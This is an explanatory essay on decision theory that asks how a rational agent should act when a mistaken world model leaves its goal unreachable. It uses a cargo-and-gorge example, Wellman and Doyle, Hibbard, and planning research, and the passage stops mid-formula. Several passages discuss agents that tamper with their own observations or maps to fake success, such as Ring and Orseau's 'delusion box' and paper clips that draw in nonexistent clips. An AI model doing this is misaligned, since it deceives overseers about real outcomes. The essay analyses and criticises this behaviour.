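# Goals built on a mistaken map of the world, and whether a rational agent should approximate a goal it cannot reach

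## What goals, utility functions and maps are

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose, given what it believes and wants. An agent is anything that can deliberate and act, usually a person. Agent foundations, a younger field, is the study of what beliefs and goals are in an idealised agent of any kind. In a textbook decision problem, the agent's goal is assumed to be achievable, although the agent may not know how to reach it and may fail.

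An agent has to state its goal in terms of its own picture of the world, and that picture may be wrong. For example, a traveller may plan to cross a river at a ford that the last flood washed away, or an alchemist may spend a lifetime looking for the stone that turns lead into gold. The traveller wants something possible that no action can now bring about, while the alchemist wants a substance that has never existed. Whether a rational agent that discovers such a mistake should get as close to its goal as it can depends on what a goal is, and in particular on how much a goal leaves unspecified about the outcomes that fall short of it.

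### Map and territory

The usual terms for a picture of the world and the world itself, "map" and "territory", come from Alfred Korzybski, a Polish engineer who built a theory of language called General Semantics. He used the comparison in a lecture to the American Mathematical Society in December 1931 and again in his book *Science and Sanity* (1933). *Maps, Territory, and Self-Reflexivity* (2026), an essay on the history of the metaphor, prints both passages. Paris, Dresden and Warsaw lie in that order from west to east. A map that puts Paris between the other two is faulty because it gets their order wrong, not because it differs from the territory, as every map does. Travellers who trust it waste effort and, in a war or a medical emergency, may come to real harm. A correct map has a structure similar to that of the territory, and Korzybski thought this was why maps are useful.

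Popular versions of the idea omit that second half. The essay traces the omission to S. I. Hayakawa, whose 1939 restatement kept the line that the map is not the territory, left out the similarity of structure, and added that no map represents all of a territory. Both points matter for an agent with a goal, because its map can be wrong as well as incomplete. The essay also criticises Korzybski for using "map" sometimes for a whole language and sometimes for a single statement, so the terms need clear definitions. The *territory* is the world as it is, whatever the agent believes about it. The *map* is the agent's model of the world, including what things exist and what its actions lead to. The *ontology* is the part of the map that specifies what kinds of things and states there are. For example, a sea chart with a symbol for sea serpents has an error in its ontology, whereas one that puts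 a harbour ten miles too far north has an error of position.

Agents have only their maps to steer by. In 1929 the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey described a belief as a "map by which we steer", as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Frank Ramsey* (2019) recounts. Ramsey added that a map extended to infinity would no longer be a map, because nobody could take it in. So even a good map is finite and has gaps. Ramsey's theory of probability as a person's own degree of belief, developed three years earlier in "Truth and Probability", is one of the sources of the standard account of rational choice.

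### Expected utility

The standard account needs two sets of numbers. One is the agent's probabilities, which measure how confident it is that an action will lead to this or that outcome. The other is a *utility function*, a numerical ranking of all the outcomes the agent considers, with higher numbers for outcomes it prefers. The expected utility of an action A is

EU(A) = Σ P(o | A) × U(o)

where the sum runs over every outcome o, P(o | A) is the probability of o if the agent does A, and U(o) is the utility of o. The rule is to choose an action whose expected utility is highest. (Decision theorists disagree about how to read "if the agent does A" in puzzles where a choice is evidence about something it cannot influence. Carrying cargo over a gorge, the example introduced further on, is not such a puzzle.)

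The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* works through the case of someone deciding whether to take an umbrella on a long walk when the probability of rain is 0.6. Being dry but encumbered has utility 5, getting wet 0, and being dry with free hands 10. Taking the umbrella yields 5 whatever the weather. Leaving it yields 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker should take it. The entry then keeps the order of the three outcomes and changes the sizes of the numbers:

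| | Wet | Dry, encumbered | Dry, free | EU of taking it | EU of leaving it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First utilities | 0 | 5 | 10 | 5 | 4 |
| Second utilities | 2 | 4 | 8 | 4 | 4.4 |

The advice reverses, so knowing which outcomes an agent prefers is not enough to determine what it should do under uncertainty. We also need to know how much more it prefers one outcome to another.

Decision theorists infer the gaps between an agent's utilities from the gambles the agent would accept. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), a traveller ranks Amsterdam lowest, Bangkok in the middle and Cardiff highest, and is indifferent between a sure trip to Bangkok and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. If Amsterdam is 0 and Cardiff is 1, Bangkok has to be 3/4, and if Amsterdam is 1 and Cardiff is 5, Bangkok has to be 4.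 The zero point and the unit are free choices, as with temperature scales, so an outcome's utility is meaningful only relative to the utilities of other outcomes.

The main argument for the rule is a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s. They proved that an agent's preferences among lotteries fit the formula, for some utility function, exactly when the preferences meet four conditions. Completeness requires that the agent can compare any two options. Transitivity requires that if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C. Continuity requires that any option ranked between two others is exactly as good as some gamble between those two. Independence requires that mixing two options with the same third prospect, in the same proportion, does not reverse their order.

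All four conditions have critics, but completeness is the one that bears on goals. Many philosophers deny that a rational agent must have a view on every pair of options. Most decision theorists adopt a weaker requirement from Richard Jeffrey, that the gaps in an agent's preferences can be filled without breaking the other conditions.

In Leonard Savage's 1954 version of the formula, the probabilities stand for the agent's own beliefs. The theory is neutral about whose list of possible states and outcomes goes into the sum. The list could include every logically possible outcome, those that an outside observer recognises, or those that the decision-maker recognises. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the last reading seems best for describing the decision-maker's own reasoning, since people can be unaware of some possibilities. On that reading, the whole calculation uses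 the agent's map rather than the territory, so an agent can do every step correctly and still come to harm from something its map leaves out.

### The gorge

An agent has a load of cargo at home, on one side of a gorge, and wants it on the far bank. Its map shows a bridge. Three outcomes matter:

- The cargo ends up on the far bank: utility 10.
- The cargo stays at home: utility 0.
- The cargo ends up stranded on a ledge halfway down the gorge: utility −5.

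Setting home at 0 is a convention. Doubling every figure and adding 10 would give 30, 10 and 0, and would leave every decision as it was. The relative spacing of the figures does affect decisions. The step from home up to the far bank is twice the step from the ledge up to home, so the agent would be indifferent between leaving the cargo at home and taking a gamble with a 1/3 chance of the far bank and a 2/3 chance of the ledge, since 1/3 × 10 + 2/3 × (−5) = 0.

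If the agent is certain that the bridge is there and will hold, setting out has an expected utility of 10 and staying has an expected utility of 0, so it should set out.

### A target and a ranking

Most people would say the agent's goal is "cargo on the far bank", but a decision theorist might point to the three numbers instead. *Two Notions of a Goal*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, calls the first kind of goal a target state, meaning a state of the world that the agent's actions aim to achieve. It calls the second a success metric, the quantity by which the agent registers how valuable a state is. In a comment on the post, its author explained that the metric measures success from the agent's own point of view, and is whatever the agent maximises when one describes it as maximising expected value. Decision theorists call this the utility function.

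A *goal state* is a state or set of states, G, that the agent aims to bring about. How much of a utility function can we recover from the instruction "reach G" alone?

Wellman and Doyle (1991) argue in *Preferential Semantics for Goals* that a goal alone gives a planning program very little guidance. Such a program takes a goal as input and searches for a sequence of actions that achieves it. The goal only divides all possible states into those that satisfy it and those that do not. If several plans would succeed, it gives no reason to pick one over another, and if no plan would succeed, it gives no guidance at all.

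Wellman and Doyle call a proposition a goal if any outcome in which it holds is at least as good as the outcome in which it fails and everything else is the same. They reject the stronger reading, on which every state in the first bin is preferred to every state in the second, with the example of a hungry monkey whose goal is to have bananas. The monkey might get them after an exhausting delay, get rotten ones, or slip on a peel on the way, so many outcomes with bananas are worse for it than many without. Achieving a goal need not raise expected utility, because the definition holds everything else equal and in practice other things seldom stay equal.

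In the gorge example, the goal fails whether the cargo is at home or on the ledge. The definition only compares an outcome where the goal holds with one where it fails, so it does not rank these two. More generally, "reach G" does not rank any two different outcomes outside G. They have the same first entry, so they must differ in the second, and the goal only compares outcomes whose second entries match.

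Even on the stronger reading, where every state in G is preferred to every state outside it, the goal does not determine how the states outside G rank. If the far bank ranks highest, home may still rank above the ledge, below it, or level with it. An owner whose insurance pays only for goods lost in transit might well prefer the ledge. That owner and the agent in the example share a goal but rank the outcomes that fall short of it differently. Five outcomes outside G can be put in strict order in 120 ways, not counting ties or differences in strength of preference. In Jeffrey's terms, the goal is a set of preferences with gaps, which can be filled coherently in a great many ways.

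A common choice is *all-or-nothing utility*, which is 1 if the agent achieves the goal and 0 otherwise, so the expected utility of an action is the probability that it achieves the goal. Wellman and Doyle mention chess as a game that roughly fits, though even there a player may care about draws and about the standing of a match. All-or-nothing utility is easily mistaken for the meaning of the goal itself, but it adds the assumption that all outcomes outside G are equally bad. Suppose that crossing the gorge gives the agent a 20 per cent chance of reaching the far bank and an 80 per cent chance of ending up on the ledge. Under all-or-nothing utility, crossing is worth 0.2 and staying home is worth 0, so the agent should cross. With the gorge example's payoffs of 10 for the far bank and −5 for the ledge, crossing is worth 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × (−5) = −2, and the agent should stay home. The ledge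 is part of the way to the far bank but worse than home, so getting closer to a goal can lower an agent's utility.

Another weakness of goals is that what counts as one depends on how one divides up the possibilities. Wellman and Doyle imagine someone who likes wearing a raincoat when out in the rain and dislikes it otherwise. If the description lets coat and weather vary separately, neither wearing the coat nor going without is a goal. If the same outcomes are described so that only rainy cases can be compared, wearing the coat becomes a goal. They suggest framing the goal in terms of something more fundamental, such as being dry. An agent that replaces its ontology changes its whole description of the possibilities and may find that its old goal is no longer well defined. This is known as an ontological crisis.

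People state goals partly because a full ranking of outcomes takes a lot of work. Wellman and Doyle grant that goals focus a search and give it a simple stopping test, and that adopting a goal expresses a commitment to pursue it, which a table of utilities does not. But goals work poorly when the person setting them does not know what is achievable. Brafman and Domshlak, in *Preference Handling*, a tutorial on systems that act on people's behalf, observe that such a person will either ask for too little and get a result that could be better, or ask for something unachievable and get no solution. Someone at a keyboard can lower the request and try again, if slowly, but that is not feasible for a machine on Mars that received its goal before departure. They propose giving the system an ordering of the alternatives, so that it can look for the best one available.

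The agent at the gorge has such an ordering, and on its map the best outcome is available. But the bridge might exist only on the map. How does a mistake like that produce a goal that no action can reach, or one that describes nothing at all? And what should the agent do once it discovers the mistake?

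## How a mistaken map produces a goal that cannot be reached

The agent at the gorge reasoned well, because setting out had the highest expected utility according to its map. If the trip goes badly, the fault is in the map. The bridge may be somewhere else, there may be no way across the gorge at all, or the mapmaker may have drawn a far bank that doesn't exist. These three errors differ in how much of the goal is left once the agent corrects them.

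### A bridge in the wrong place

Suppose the agent is not quite certain. Its map puts the bridge at a bend in the gorge, and the agent thinks there is a 95 per cent chance that the cargo will get across and a 5 per cent chance that it will fall onto the ledge. Going upstream looks like a poor idea because the agent expects only a 10 per cent chance of finding another crossing there, and would otherwise bring the cargo home.

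In reality, the bridge at the bend has collapsed, mist hides the gap, and there is a sound bridge two miles upstream. Someone with a correct map would expect an attempt to cross at the bend to end with the cargo on the ledge nine times in ten and with a safe retreat one time in ten. They would give the upstream bridge the same odds that the agent gives the bridge at the bend.

| Action | Expected utility by the agent's map | Expected utility by a correct map |
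|---|---|---|
| Cross at the bend | 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × (−5) = 9.25 | 0.9 × (−5) + 0.1 × 0 = −4.5 |
| Go upstream | 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 0 = 1 | 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × (−5) = 9.25 |
| Stay at home | 0 | 0 |

Crossing at the bend ranks first under the agent's probabilities but last under the correct ones. The goal itself is sound, and a different plan would achieve it.

A wrong probability harms the agent only when it changes which action ranks highest, and many such errors do not. With the ledge as the alternative, the agent should cross any bridge whose chance of holding is above 1/3, its point of indifference. If it believes the chance is 0.95 when it is really 0.5, it is still right to cross.

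The map can also misplace the goal. The survey *Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026) describes a drone that delivers pizza. Its goal is harmless, but its map labels a highway as the delivery address, so it sets the pizza down in traffic. The drone could fly to the right address. Unlike the cargo agent, which learns of its mistake when the cargo falls, the drone may log a successful delivery and never look for an error.

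### Wrong map or different goal?

Someone who saw the pizza land on the highway could conclude that the agent wanted to deliver it but had a bad map, or that the agent had a good map and wanted to block traffic. As Levine notes, many combinations of map and goal fit the same behaviour, so we can't tell from behaviour which one is right without further assumptions.

In the gorge example, suppose a saboteur announces a probability α of cutting the bridge, which would drop the cargo onto the ledge, and the agent stops setting out once α passes 0.6. If its utilities are 10 for getting the cargo across, 0 for not setting out and −5 for the ledge, it is indifferent when the chance of crossing is 1/3. It must therefore believe that an uncut bridge holds with probability 5/6, because 0.4 × 5/6 = 1/3. But an agent that trusted the bridge completely and rated the ledge at about −6.7 would stop at the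 same α.

An onlooker who already knows an agent's utilities can infer its beliefs from the point at which it switches choices. Levine describes a theorem by Richens and Everitt that applies this inference repeatedly. If an agent chooses nearly optimally under each of a wide family of changes to its environment, and knows which change is in force, then its choices determine an approximately correct causal model of whatever affects its utility. The theorem assumes that the agent's decision does not alter the conditions that determine its score. A companion result, with Abel, covers agents that pursue goals made of n sequential steps. The error in the model extracted from their choices shrinks in proportion to 1/√n.

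An agent that succeeds in many altered circumstances therefore cannot have a badly wrong map of them. We should expect a mistake such as a misplaced bridge to mislead agents that are competent in a narrow range of circumstances, or competent agents in a new environment.

### No way across

If the upstream bridge is missing too, nothing the agent can do will get the cargo to the far bank. Its goal is then *unrealisable*, meaning that no available action can bring it about in the territory. This is true whatever probabilities the agent assigns. The agent may still believe there is a 95 per cent chance of a bridge at the bend, so that the goal looks almost certain to succeed.

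On a correct map, crossing at the bend is still worth −4.5. Going upstream now ends with the cargo back at home and is worth 0, the same as never leaving. The description "cargo on the far bank" is still clear. A surveyor could say that the cargo is forty metres short of the far bank and what would make the goal reachable, such as a bridge.

Whether a goal is realisable can also change over time. The traveller could cross at the ford until the flood. An agent can also make its own goal unrealisable, for example by burning the only rope it could have used to achieve that goal.

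### A far bank that does not exist

The mapmaker may have drawn a gorge where the land ends in a sea cliff. Home and the ledge partway down are real, but the agent has assigned its highest utility to reaching the opposite side, which does not exist.

In the expected utility formula, this case is the same as the gorge with no crossing, because the outcome worth 10 has probability zero in both. But a corrected map would still show a far bank at the gorge and would show none at the cliff. Since the cliff has no far bank, nobody can say how many metres the cargo is from it or what would have to change for the cargo to reach it.

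Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, describes how a designer could build this failure into a machine. If the designer knows the environment completely, as in chess, the goal can refer directly to parts of a ready-made model. The physical world is too complicated for that, so the agent has to learn its model, and the designer has to write the goal before the model exists. The designer therefore specifies the goal, perhaps with a description or a set of pictures, and the agent later looks for something in its model that fits. One of Hibbard's examples is a utility function that equals 1 when John Smith is healthy and 0 otherwise. The agent has to find what in its model corresponds to John Smith and to his health.

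The search can find no match, or it can find several candidates with no basis for choosing among them. In the first case, Hibbard writes, the agent may fail, or it may keep studying its environment in the hope of finding a match. An alchemist still looking for the philosopher's stone in old age is doing the latter.

Hibbard expects designers to know enough about the physical world to write specifications that will match something in the agent's model of it. That is reasonable for a goal about John Smith, but less so for goals at the edge of current knowledge. An eighteenth-century chemist who set out to bottle phlogiston, the supposed substance of fire, would have had a specification that fit the science of the day, but nothing in the world matched it. When a specification fails to match because the agent has replaced its whole ontology, Peter de Blanc calls the failure an ontological crisis.

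A specification that matches the wrong thing in an agent's map may be worse than one that matches nothing. The drone's specification, "the delivery address", matched something in its map, and the drone had no reason to doubt the match.

### Programs that plan for impossible targets

Some planning programs make these errors often enough for researchers to count them. These programs learn a model of their environment and use it to propose targets, which are states to aim for on the way to a larger goal. In *Rejecting Hallucinated State Targets during Planning*, Zhao, Sylvain and colleagues (2024) studied what happens when the model proposes a target that the program can never reach.

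In a small grid game built for the research, the player crosses a field of lava to find a sword and a shield and then fights a monster. The player cannot drop either item, so once it has the sword, it can never return to a state without one, such as the state it began in. Other proposed targets can never occur from any starting point. Some of these look sensible, such as a player standing on a square with lava on every side, and some are absurd, such as a board with no player. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a thesis that restates the research, calls targets that the player cannot reach from its present state "temporarily unreachable" and those that can never occur "permanently unreachable".

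Permanently unreachable goals include two of the errors at the gorge. The player surrounded by lava resembles a far bank with no crossing, since anyone can describe it, while the board without a player is closer to a far bank that does not exist. The difference doesn't matter to a planner that only has to decide whether to set off, because the chance of arriving is zero in both cases.

In one of the programs tested, about 3 per cent of the proposed targets could never occur and about 5 per cent were real states that the player could no longer reach. Even these low rates can do a lot of damage, because one impossible step can ruin a whole chain of subgoals, and a planner that does not check whether it can reach a target may choose an impossible one for the rewards that seem to follow it.

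Zhao and colleagues attribute the problem partly to how the programs are trained. A common method takes states the program happened to reach and treats them afterward as if they had been its targets, so the program sees many targets it can reach and hardly any it cannot. The researchers added a component that estimates how many steps away a target is, and they also trained it on the model's own proposals and on states from earlier games. The estimate for an impossible target keeps rising, and the program learns to reject that target. The programs then planned around impossible targets less often and did better on levels they had not seen before.

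The researchers also describe the opposite mistake, in which a program takes a reachable target for an unreachable one and turns to something riskier. An agent makes this mistake if it finds the bridge at the bend gone and decides that nobody can cross the gorge, when there is a sound bridge two miles away.

A goal that covers several states is more robust to a mistaken map. Zhao and colleagues prove that removing unreachable states from a target doesn't change the chance of reaching it, so a target is unreachable only if every state in it is. An agent told to get the cargo to the far bank or the harbour still has a reachable goal if only the far bank is unreachable.

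### Does an agent aim at the world or at its map?

An agent with any of these errors acts on its map, but it can still aim at a result in the world. If it could aim only at the map, an unreachable goal would hardly matter, because the agent could redraw the map until it showed the cargo on the far bank.

One parable argues against the idea that an agent can only pursue things inside its own head. In it, a robot offered a choice of trinkets always does whatever will leave it with the most stamps. Some philosophers discover that it knows the world only through sensors and an internal model, and conclude that it must be maximising a stamp counter in its memory rather than real stamps. Someone then offers it either one stamp or a large boost to the counter, and it takes the stamp. The philosophers explain this by inventing an inner quantity, "stampyness", and claiming that refusing the boost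 gave the robot a lot of it. When the robot turns down an even larger boost for the stamp, they invent another inner quantity to explain that.

The robot's counter is as much a physical object as the box of stamps, and the robot can change either one only by acting. The philosophers wrongly assume that it has some special access to its own memory. The robot's program predicts how many stamps each action would put in the box and picks the action with the highest number. Someone could build a robot that maximised its counter instead, and offering a robot the boost would be a good way to tell which kind it is.

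A comic sketch on LessWrong makes the opposite case. A group of talking paper clips keeps a map of the world's paper clips, and a counter gives them a point for each one on the map. A junior clip soon starts drawing in clips that don't exist. The author argued in the comments that an agent can check its success only against its map, so achieving a goal can only mean getting the map to show it achieved. A commenter replied that the agent can already use its current map to predict what would happen if it tampered with the map.

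To illustrate that reply with numbers, suppose the gorge agent could stay at home and paint the cargo onto the far side of its map. According to its present map, the cargo would still be at home, which is worth 0, while crossing at the bend is worth 9.25. The agent can also predict that the repainted map would show the cargo across, but its utility function assigns no value to that. An agent whose utility depended on what its future map showed would value painting at the full 10 and prefer it. *Unnatural Categories Are Optimized for Deception* treats such an agent as badly designed, because it makes its map look better instead of using an accurate map to improve the territory.

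The sketch includes a request for a toy program that might settle the matter, and Hibbard supplies two small worked examples of this kind in response to Ring and Orseau, who imagined a "delusion box" that lets an agent overwrite its own observations. If the agent's reward is part of what it observes, the reward is always 1 with the box and averages some lower figure r without it. If the agent gives probability P to the box's existence, trying to use it is worth at least P, and ignoring it is worth at most rP + (1 − P). When r is 0.6, trying to use the box is worth more once P passes about 0.71, and the agent can raise P by exploring. Ring and Orseau argue similarly about an agent with all-or-nothing utility whose observations decide whether the goal counts as achieved.

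Hibbard's agent computes its utility from the state of the world as inferred by its model. In the first example, the world consists of three on-off variables. The agent observes two of them and scores 1 at each step if it matches the third, which it has to infer. It can also overwrite its observations. The hidden variable always repeats the value that one of the visible variables had a step earlier, so an agent that keeps observing can be right every time. If the agent overwrites its observations, it has to extrapolate, and because the visible variable breaks its usual pattern 1 per cent of the time, the accuracy of its guesses slowly falls towards chance. The agent therefore chooses not to overwrite its observations, because doing so would lower its expected utility.

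Hibbard gives examples but no proof for agents in general. He also notes that in a perfectly predictable world, an agent that had learned the right model would no longer value observing. But one working example refutes the claim that no agent can aim at anything beyond its map.

People may be built differently. In another LessWrong exchange, a commenter imagined having to choose between two futures for a sister on Mars and then forgetting the choice. In the first, she is well but the two never hear from each other again. In the second, she dies and an unfeeling chatbot impersonates her in cheerful weekly chats. The commenter would pick the first without hesitation.

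An opponent answered that this choice merely avoids the pain of imagining her death, and that human preferences are no more about the outside world than a thermostat's are. This repeats the "stampyness" argument, since one can always name a feeling that a choice must have served. The opponent's stronger point was that the commenter had never asked whether the sister would rather die than live cut off on Mars; people do sometimes settle for the feeling of having helped.

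The comparison with a thermostat is also weaker than it looks, because a thermostat has no model of what its actions do. In Levine's example, someone connects a thermostat's output to an air conditioner instead of a heater, and the thermostat then drives the cooling harder as the room gets colder. An agent would need such a model to keep the room warm after that change.

People can also care about things they don't notice. *The Pointers Problem*, a post about AI systems that try to learn a person's wishes, describes someone ranking pictures of two possible worlds. A genocide is under way in a remote part of one world, but the pictures hardly show it, so the person ranks the two about equally. The person would still prefer the world without the genocide.

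An agent can therefore use its map to choose actions while its goal concerns the territory, provided that the goal's terms refer to something in the territory. The critic of the paper-clip sketch made an exception for goals whose terms refer to nothing there, and thought a utility function should change when discoveries show that it rests on a fundamental misconception. The sea cliff is such a case.

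### Do goal states exist outside the map?

A series of LessWrong posts argues that every goal is like the far bank at the sea cliff. The posts draw on semiotics, the study of signs, to challenge the orthogonality thesis, which is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal.

The argument begins with the premise that a sign has meaning only by contrast with other signs, so representing anything means dividing reality into categories. These categories do not come from physics. One post in the series, *the impossibility of a rational intelligence optimizer*, says that there are no maps at the level of quarks, and asks why we should speak of separate particles when there is only one wave function for the whole universe. Because a goal is a sign for one state as opposed to others, the series concludes that a goal state exists only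 inside a system of signs and never "out there".

Another conclusion in the series is that goals must shift as agents learn, because new knowledge changes how an agent's signs relate to each other. A simple program trained to find yellow cheese in a maze has a goal that refers to nothing outside the maze. A far more intelligent program would understand that the maze is part of a computer game, and might come to want somebody to run the game with the cheese in it. On this view, the two programs no longer have the same goal.

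The series later contrasts a clockwork automaton, which has a fixed stock of goals, with Galatea, its living copy, who can want things that do not exist yet. This is possible because a goal can specify its object by the role it must fill. For example, physicists looking for a theory of quantum gravity have no particular theory in mind, only a gap in physics that such a theory would fill. Hibbard's specifications work the same way and carry the same risk that nothing fits the role.

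Among other objections, commenters argued that a goal need not single out one best state or differ from every alternative, since a utility function only has to rank some states above others. The author replied that the posts concern states as the agent represents them, whether or not they correspond to anything outside the agent. This defends the claim about signs but leaves open whether the actual world can satisfy a goal.

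Another commenter suggested describing the agent's goal in the observer's terms. The observer can then say that the more intelligent program has a richer idea of the cheese without saying that it wants something else. The commenter admitted that any behaviour fits many possible goals until one makes assumptions about the agent. The onlooker had the same difficulty with the drone.

A further objection was that two definitions can differ in form but always pick out the same things. For example, mathematicians sometimes treat the real numbers as basic objects and sometimes construct them from the rationals. The author counted these as two different signs that share a name, but an agent that switched between such definitions would have no reason to act differently.

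The series is right that describing a goal takes categories and that categories belong to the map, but the territory can still make the description true or false. People invented the word "bank", but whether a crate gets across a gorge does not depend on the words they choose. If goal states existed only in the map, the drone could not be wrong about having delivered the pizza. *the impossibility of a rational intelligence optimizer* itself grants that signs can express things that reflect reality and things that do not. Given that, the misplaced bridge and the missing crossing are ordinary mistakes about a world that the agent's words describe well enough.

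At the sea cliff, "far bank" refers to nothing, so the 10 that the agent assigned to it is no longer the value of anything. "Home" and "ledge" still refer to real places, and the agent has no reason to revise their values of 0 and −5.

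## What expected utility recommends when the goal is out of reach

Suppose the agent accepts that it can't get its cargo across the gorge. It still rates home at 0 and the ledge at −5, which is enough to choose between them. Any plan that would probably leave the cargo on the ledge is worth less than leaving it at home, so the agent should leave it at home. On this view, a rational agent needs no special rule for unreachable goals. It maximises expected utility over the outcomes its actions can still bring about, just as it would if the bridge were standing.

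The view depends on separating what an agent wants from what it can have. Gilboa, Rouziou and Sibony (2018), in *Decision Theory Made Relevant*, describe two ways of confusing them: wishful thinking, in which a person believes an outcome is possible because it would be good, and "sour grapes", in which a person decides an outcome is not worth having because it is out of reach. The loss of the bridge changes the agent's probabilities but gives it no reason to value the far bank at less than 10. An agent that did so might turn down a neighbour's later offer to build a new bridge at a fair price.

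How much guidance expected utility gives depends on how the utility function values outcomes that fall short of the goal. The gorge agent gives each of these outcomes its own value, while an agent with all-or-nothing utility values them all equally.

### No chance at all

With all-or-nothing utility (1 if the goal G is achieved, 0 otherwise), the expected utility of an action A is P(G | A), the chance that it achieves G. If the agent knows that no available action can achieve G, then P(G | A) is 0 for every action, so all actions tie for the highest expected utility. The agent can leave the cargo at home, push it onto the ledge, set fire to it or do nothing at all, and still maximize expected utility. The tie remains if achieving the goal is worth a and everything else is worth b, because EU(A) = b + (a − b) × P(G | A), which is b for every action.

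Few agents are certain that nothing can work. Suppose this agent is 99 per cent confident that nobody can cross the gorge and 1 per cent confident that there is a crossing it hasn't found. If nobody can cross, all its actions are worth 0, so that possibility adds nothing to any action's expected utility and can't affect which is highest. The choice therefore depends only on the 1 per cent possibility, and the agent should act as if there were a crossing. Ross (2006), in *Rejecting ethical deflationism*, argues similarly that if an ethical theory holds that no action is better or worse than any other, we should reject it as a basis for action, however probable it is.

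The argument doesn't apply to the agent with the original utilities. That agent prefers home to the ledge even if nobody can cross, so the 99 per cent still affects its decision.

### One chance in a billion

Suppose the agent can leave the cargo at home, where there is a one-in-a-billion chance that a passing crane crew will lift it across. Its other option is to strap the cargo to a home-made glider, which has a two-in-a-billion chance of landing on the far bank and will otherwise drop the cargo on the ledge.

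| | Leave it at home | Launch the glider |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of success | 0.000000001 | 0.000000002 |
| EU, all-or-nothing | 0.000000001 | 0.000000002 |
| EU, original utilities | 0.00000001 | about −5 |

With all-or-nothing utility, the agent should launch the glider, even though it will almost certainly lose the cargo. Launching adds only a tiny chance of reaching the goal, but the utility function includes no penalty for losses, even if building the glider uses up everything the agent owns.

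Lester Dubins and Leonard Savage studied a less extreme case in *How to Gamble If You Must* (reissued in 2014). A gambler has $1,000 and needs $10,000 by morning, and any smaller sum is useless. The only bets available are slightly unfair, so the chance of success is below 1 in 10 however the gambler plays. If the gambler can repeat one kind of bet at fixed odds, an optimal strategy is "bold play", which means staking everything each time, or just enough to reach the target if that is less.

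On an American roulette wheel, a bet on red pays even money and wins 18 times in 38. A bold player trying to turn $1,000 into $10,000 stakes $1,000, then $2,000, then $4,000, and at $8,000 stakes only the $2,000 still needed. The chance of reaching $10,000 this way is about 8.2 per cent. A cautious player who bets a dollar at a time is almost certain to go broke first, because the house's small advantage adds up over thousands of bets. If less than $10,000 is worth nothing, expected utility therefore favours the bold player's strategy, even though we would ordinarily call it reckless.

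### A small second term

Now give the agent a slight interest in something besides its goal. Let v be a number between 0 and 1 that measures this other interest, and let ε be a small positive weight:

U(o) = 1 + ε × v(o) if the goal holds in o, and ε × v(o) if it does not

The expected utility of an action is then P(G | A) plus ε times the expected value of v. When some action has a fair chance of success, the second term hardly matters. Suppose ε is one in a million, and v is 1 when the cargo is intact and 0 when it is wrecked. The agent would then risk the cargo for any action that raises its chance of success by more than about one in a million. The glider raises it by one in a billion, so the agent should leave the cargo at home.

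Once the goal is ruled out, P(G | A) is 0 for every action and only ε × v remains. Multiplying all the scores by the same positive number doesn't change their order, so v alone now determines the choice, however small ε is, even though its effect was too small to notice while the bridge stood.

The goal doesn't determine v. If v measures whether the cargo is intact, the cargo should stay at home. If the owner's insurance pays only for goods lost in transit, v may be highest on the ledge, and the owner should then push the cargo over the edge. If v rose with every metre towards the far bank, the agent would get as close as it could, but it would need some reason to care about those metres, which is discussed in the section on graded measures of partial success.

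### Planners that put the goal above any cost

Designers of planning programs face the same choice when they decide how a program should weigh success against cost. *GUBS* (Freire and Delgado, 2017) considers a decision-maker who prefers any course of events that reaches the goal to any that does not, whatever each costs, and who prefers the one with the lower cost when two reach it. This condition is stronger than Wellman and Doyle's definition of a goal, which compares success and failure only when everything else, including cost, is the same.

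In their example, a person wants to cross a river. A safe bridge is 10,000 metres upstream. The person can also swim from any point on the bank, but each stroke has a 20 per cent chance of making no headway, in which case the current carries the swimmer towards a waterfall. Starting farther upstream reduces the danger.

An existing method picks the plans with the highest chance of success and uses expected cost only to break ties. Under this method, the person walks all the way to the bridge, even if swimming after a much shorter walk is nearly as safe. Freire and Delgado prove that for any extra cost, however large, and any gain in the chance of success, however small, there is a problem in which the method accepts that cost for at most that gain.

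Their alternative adds a fixed bonus for success to a utility for cost:

U = u(C) + K if the agent reaches the goal, and u(C) if it does not

Here C is the total cost, and u is a bounded function that falls as C rises. If K is larger than the range of u, even the success with the highest cost is better than the failure with the lowest, as the decision-maker wanted. The agent can still accept a slightly lower chance of success to save a lot of effort, because expected utility weights K by the probability of success.

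Suppose one plan succeeds 90 per cent of the time at a cost of 1,000 and another succeeds 89 per cent of the time at a cost of 1. If u has a range of 1, a bonus K above 89 guarantees that the agent takes the first plan, while a smaller bonus may let it take the second. If K only equals the range of u and some plan is certain to succeed, the agent might in theory choose a plan that works only half the time. In Freire and Delgado's simulations of the river, agents with that bonus still got across more than 96 per cent of the time.

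An agent can therefore rank every success above every failure and still refuse to risk everything on a one-in-a-billion chance of success. Ranking outcomes this way does not require the agent to prefer whichever gamble makes success more likely.

When the goal is out of reach, K no longer affects the choice and only the cost matters. A person who knows that the bridge is gone and that nobody can swim the river should stay put if that costs nothing. If every hour costs something until the person arrives, the total cost of every plan grows without limit. Because u has a lower bound, all plans then have the same value and tie again. A designer can avoid this by letting the agent stop.

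### Outcomes with probability zero

In all of these calculations, the unreachable outcome keeps its utility and has a probability of zero. In Richard Jeffrey's version of decision theory, it has no utility at all. Jeffrey assigns desirabilities to propositions, including propositions about what the agent will do. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets it out, the desirability of a proposition p is an average over the different ways p could be true:

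Des(p) = Σ Des(pᵢ) × P(pᵢ | p)

P(pᵢ | p) is the probability of pᵢ given p. The usual way to calculate it is to divide the probability that both are true by the probability of p. If p has probability zero, the formula divides zero by zero and gives no answer.

A commenter on the LessWrong post *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* gives an equivalent rule that shows why no number would do. For two propositions X and Y that can't both be true,

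U(X or Y) = (P(X) × U(X) + P(Y) × U(Y)) / (P(X) + P(Y))

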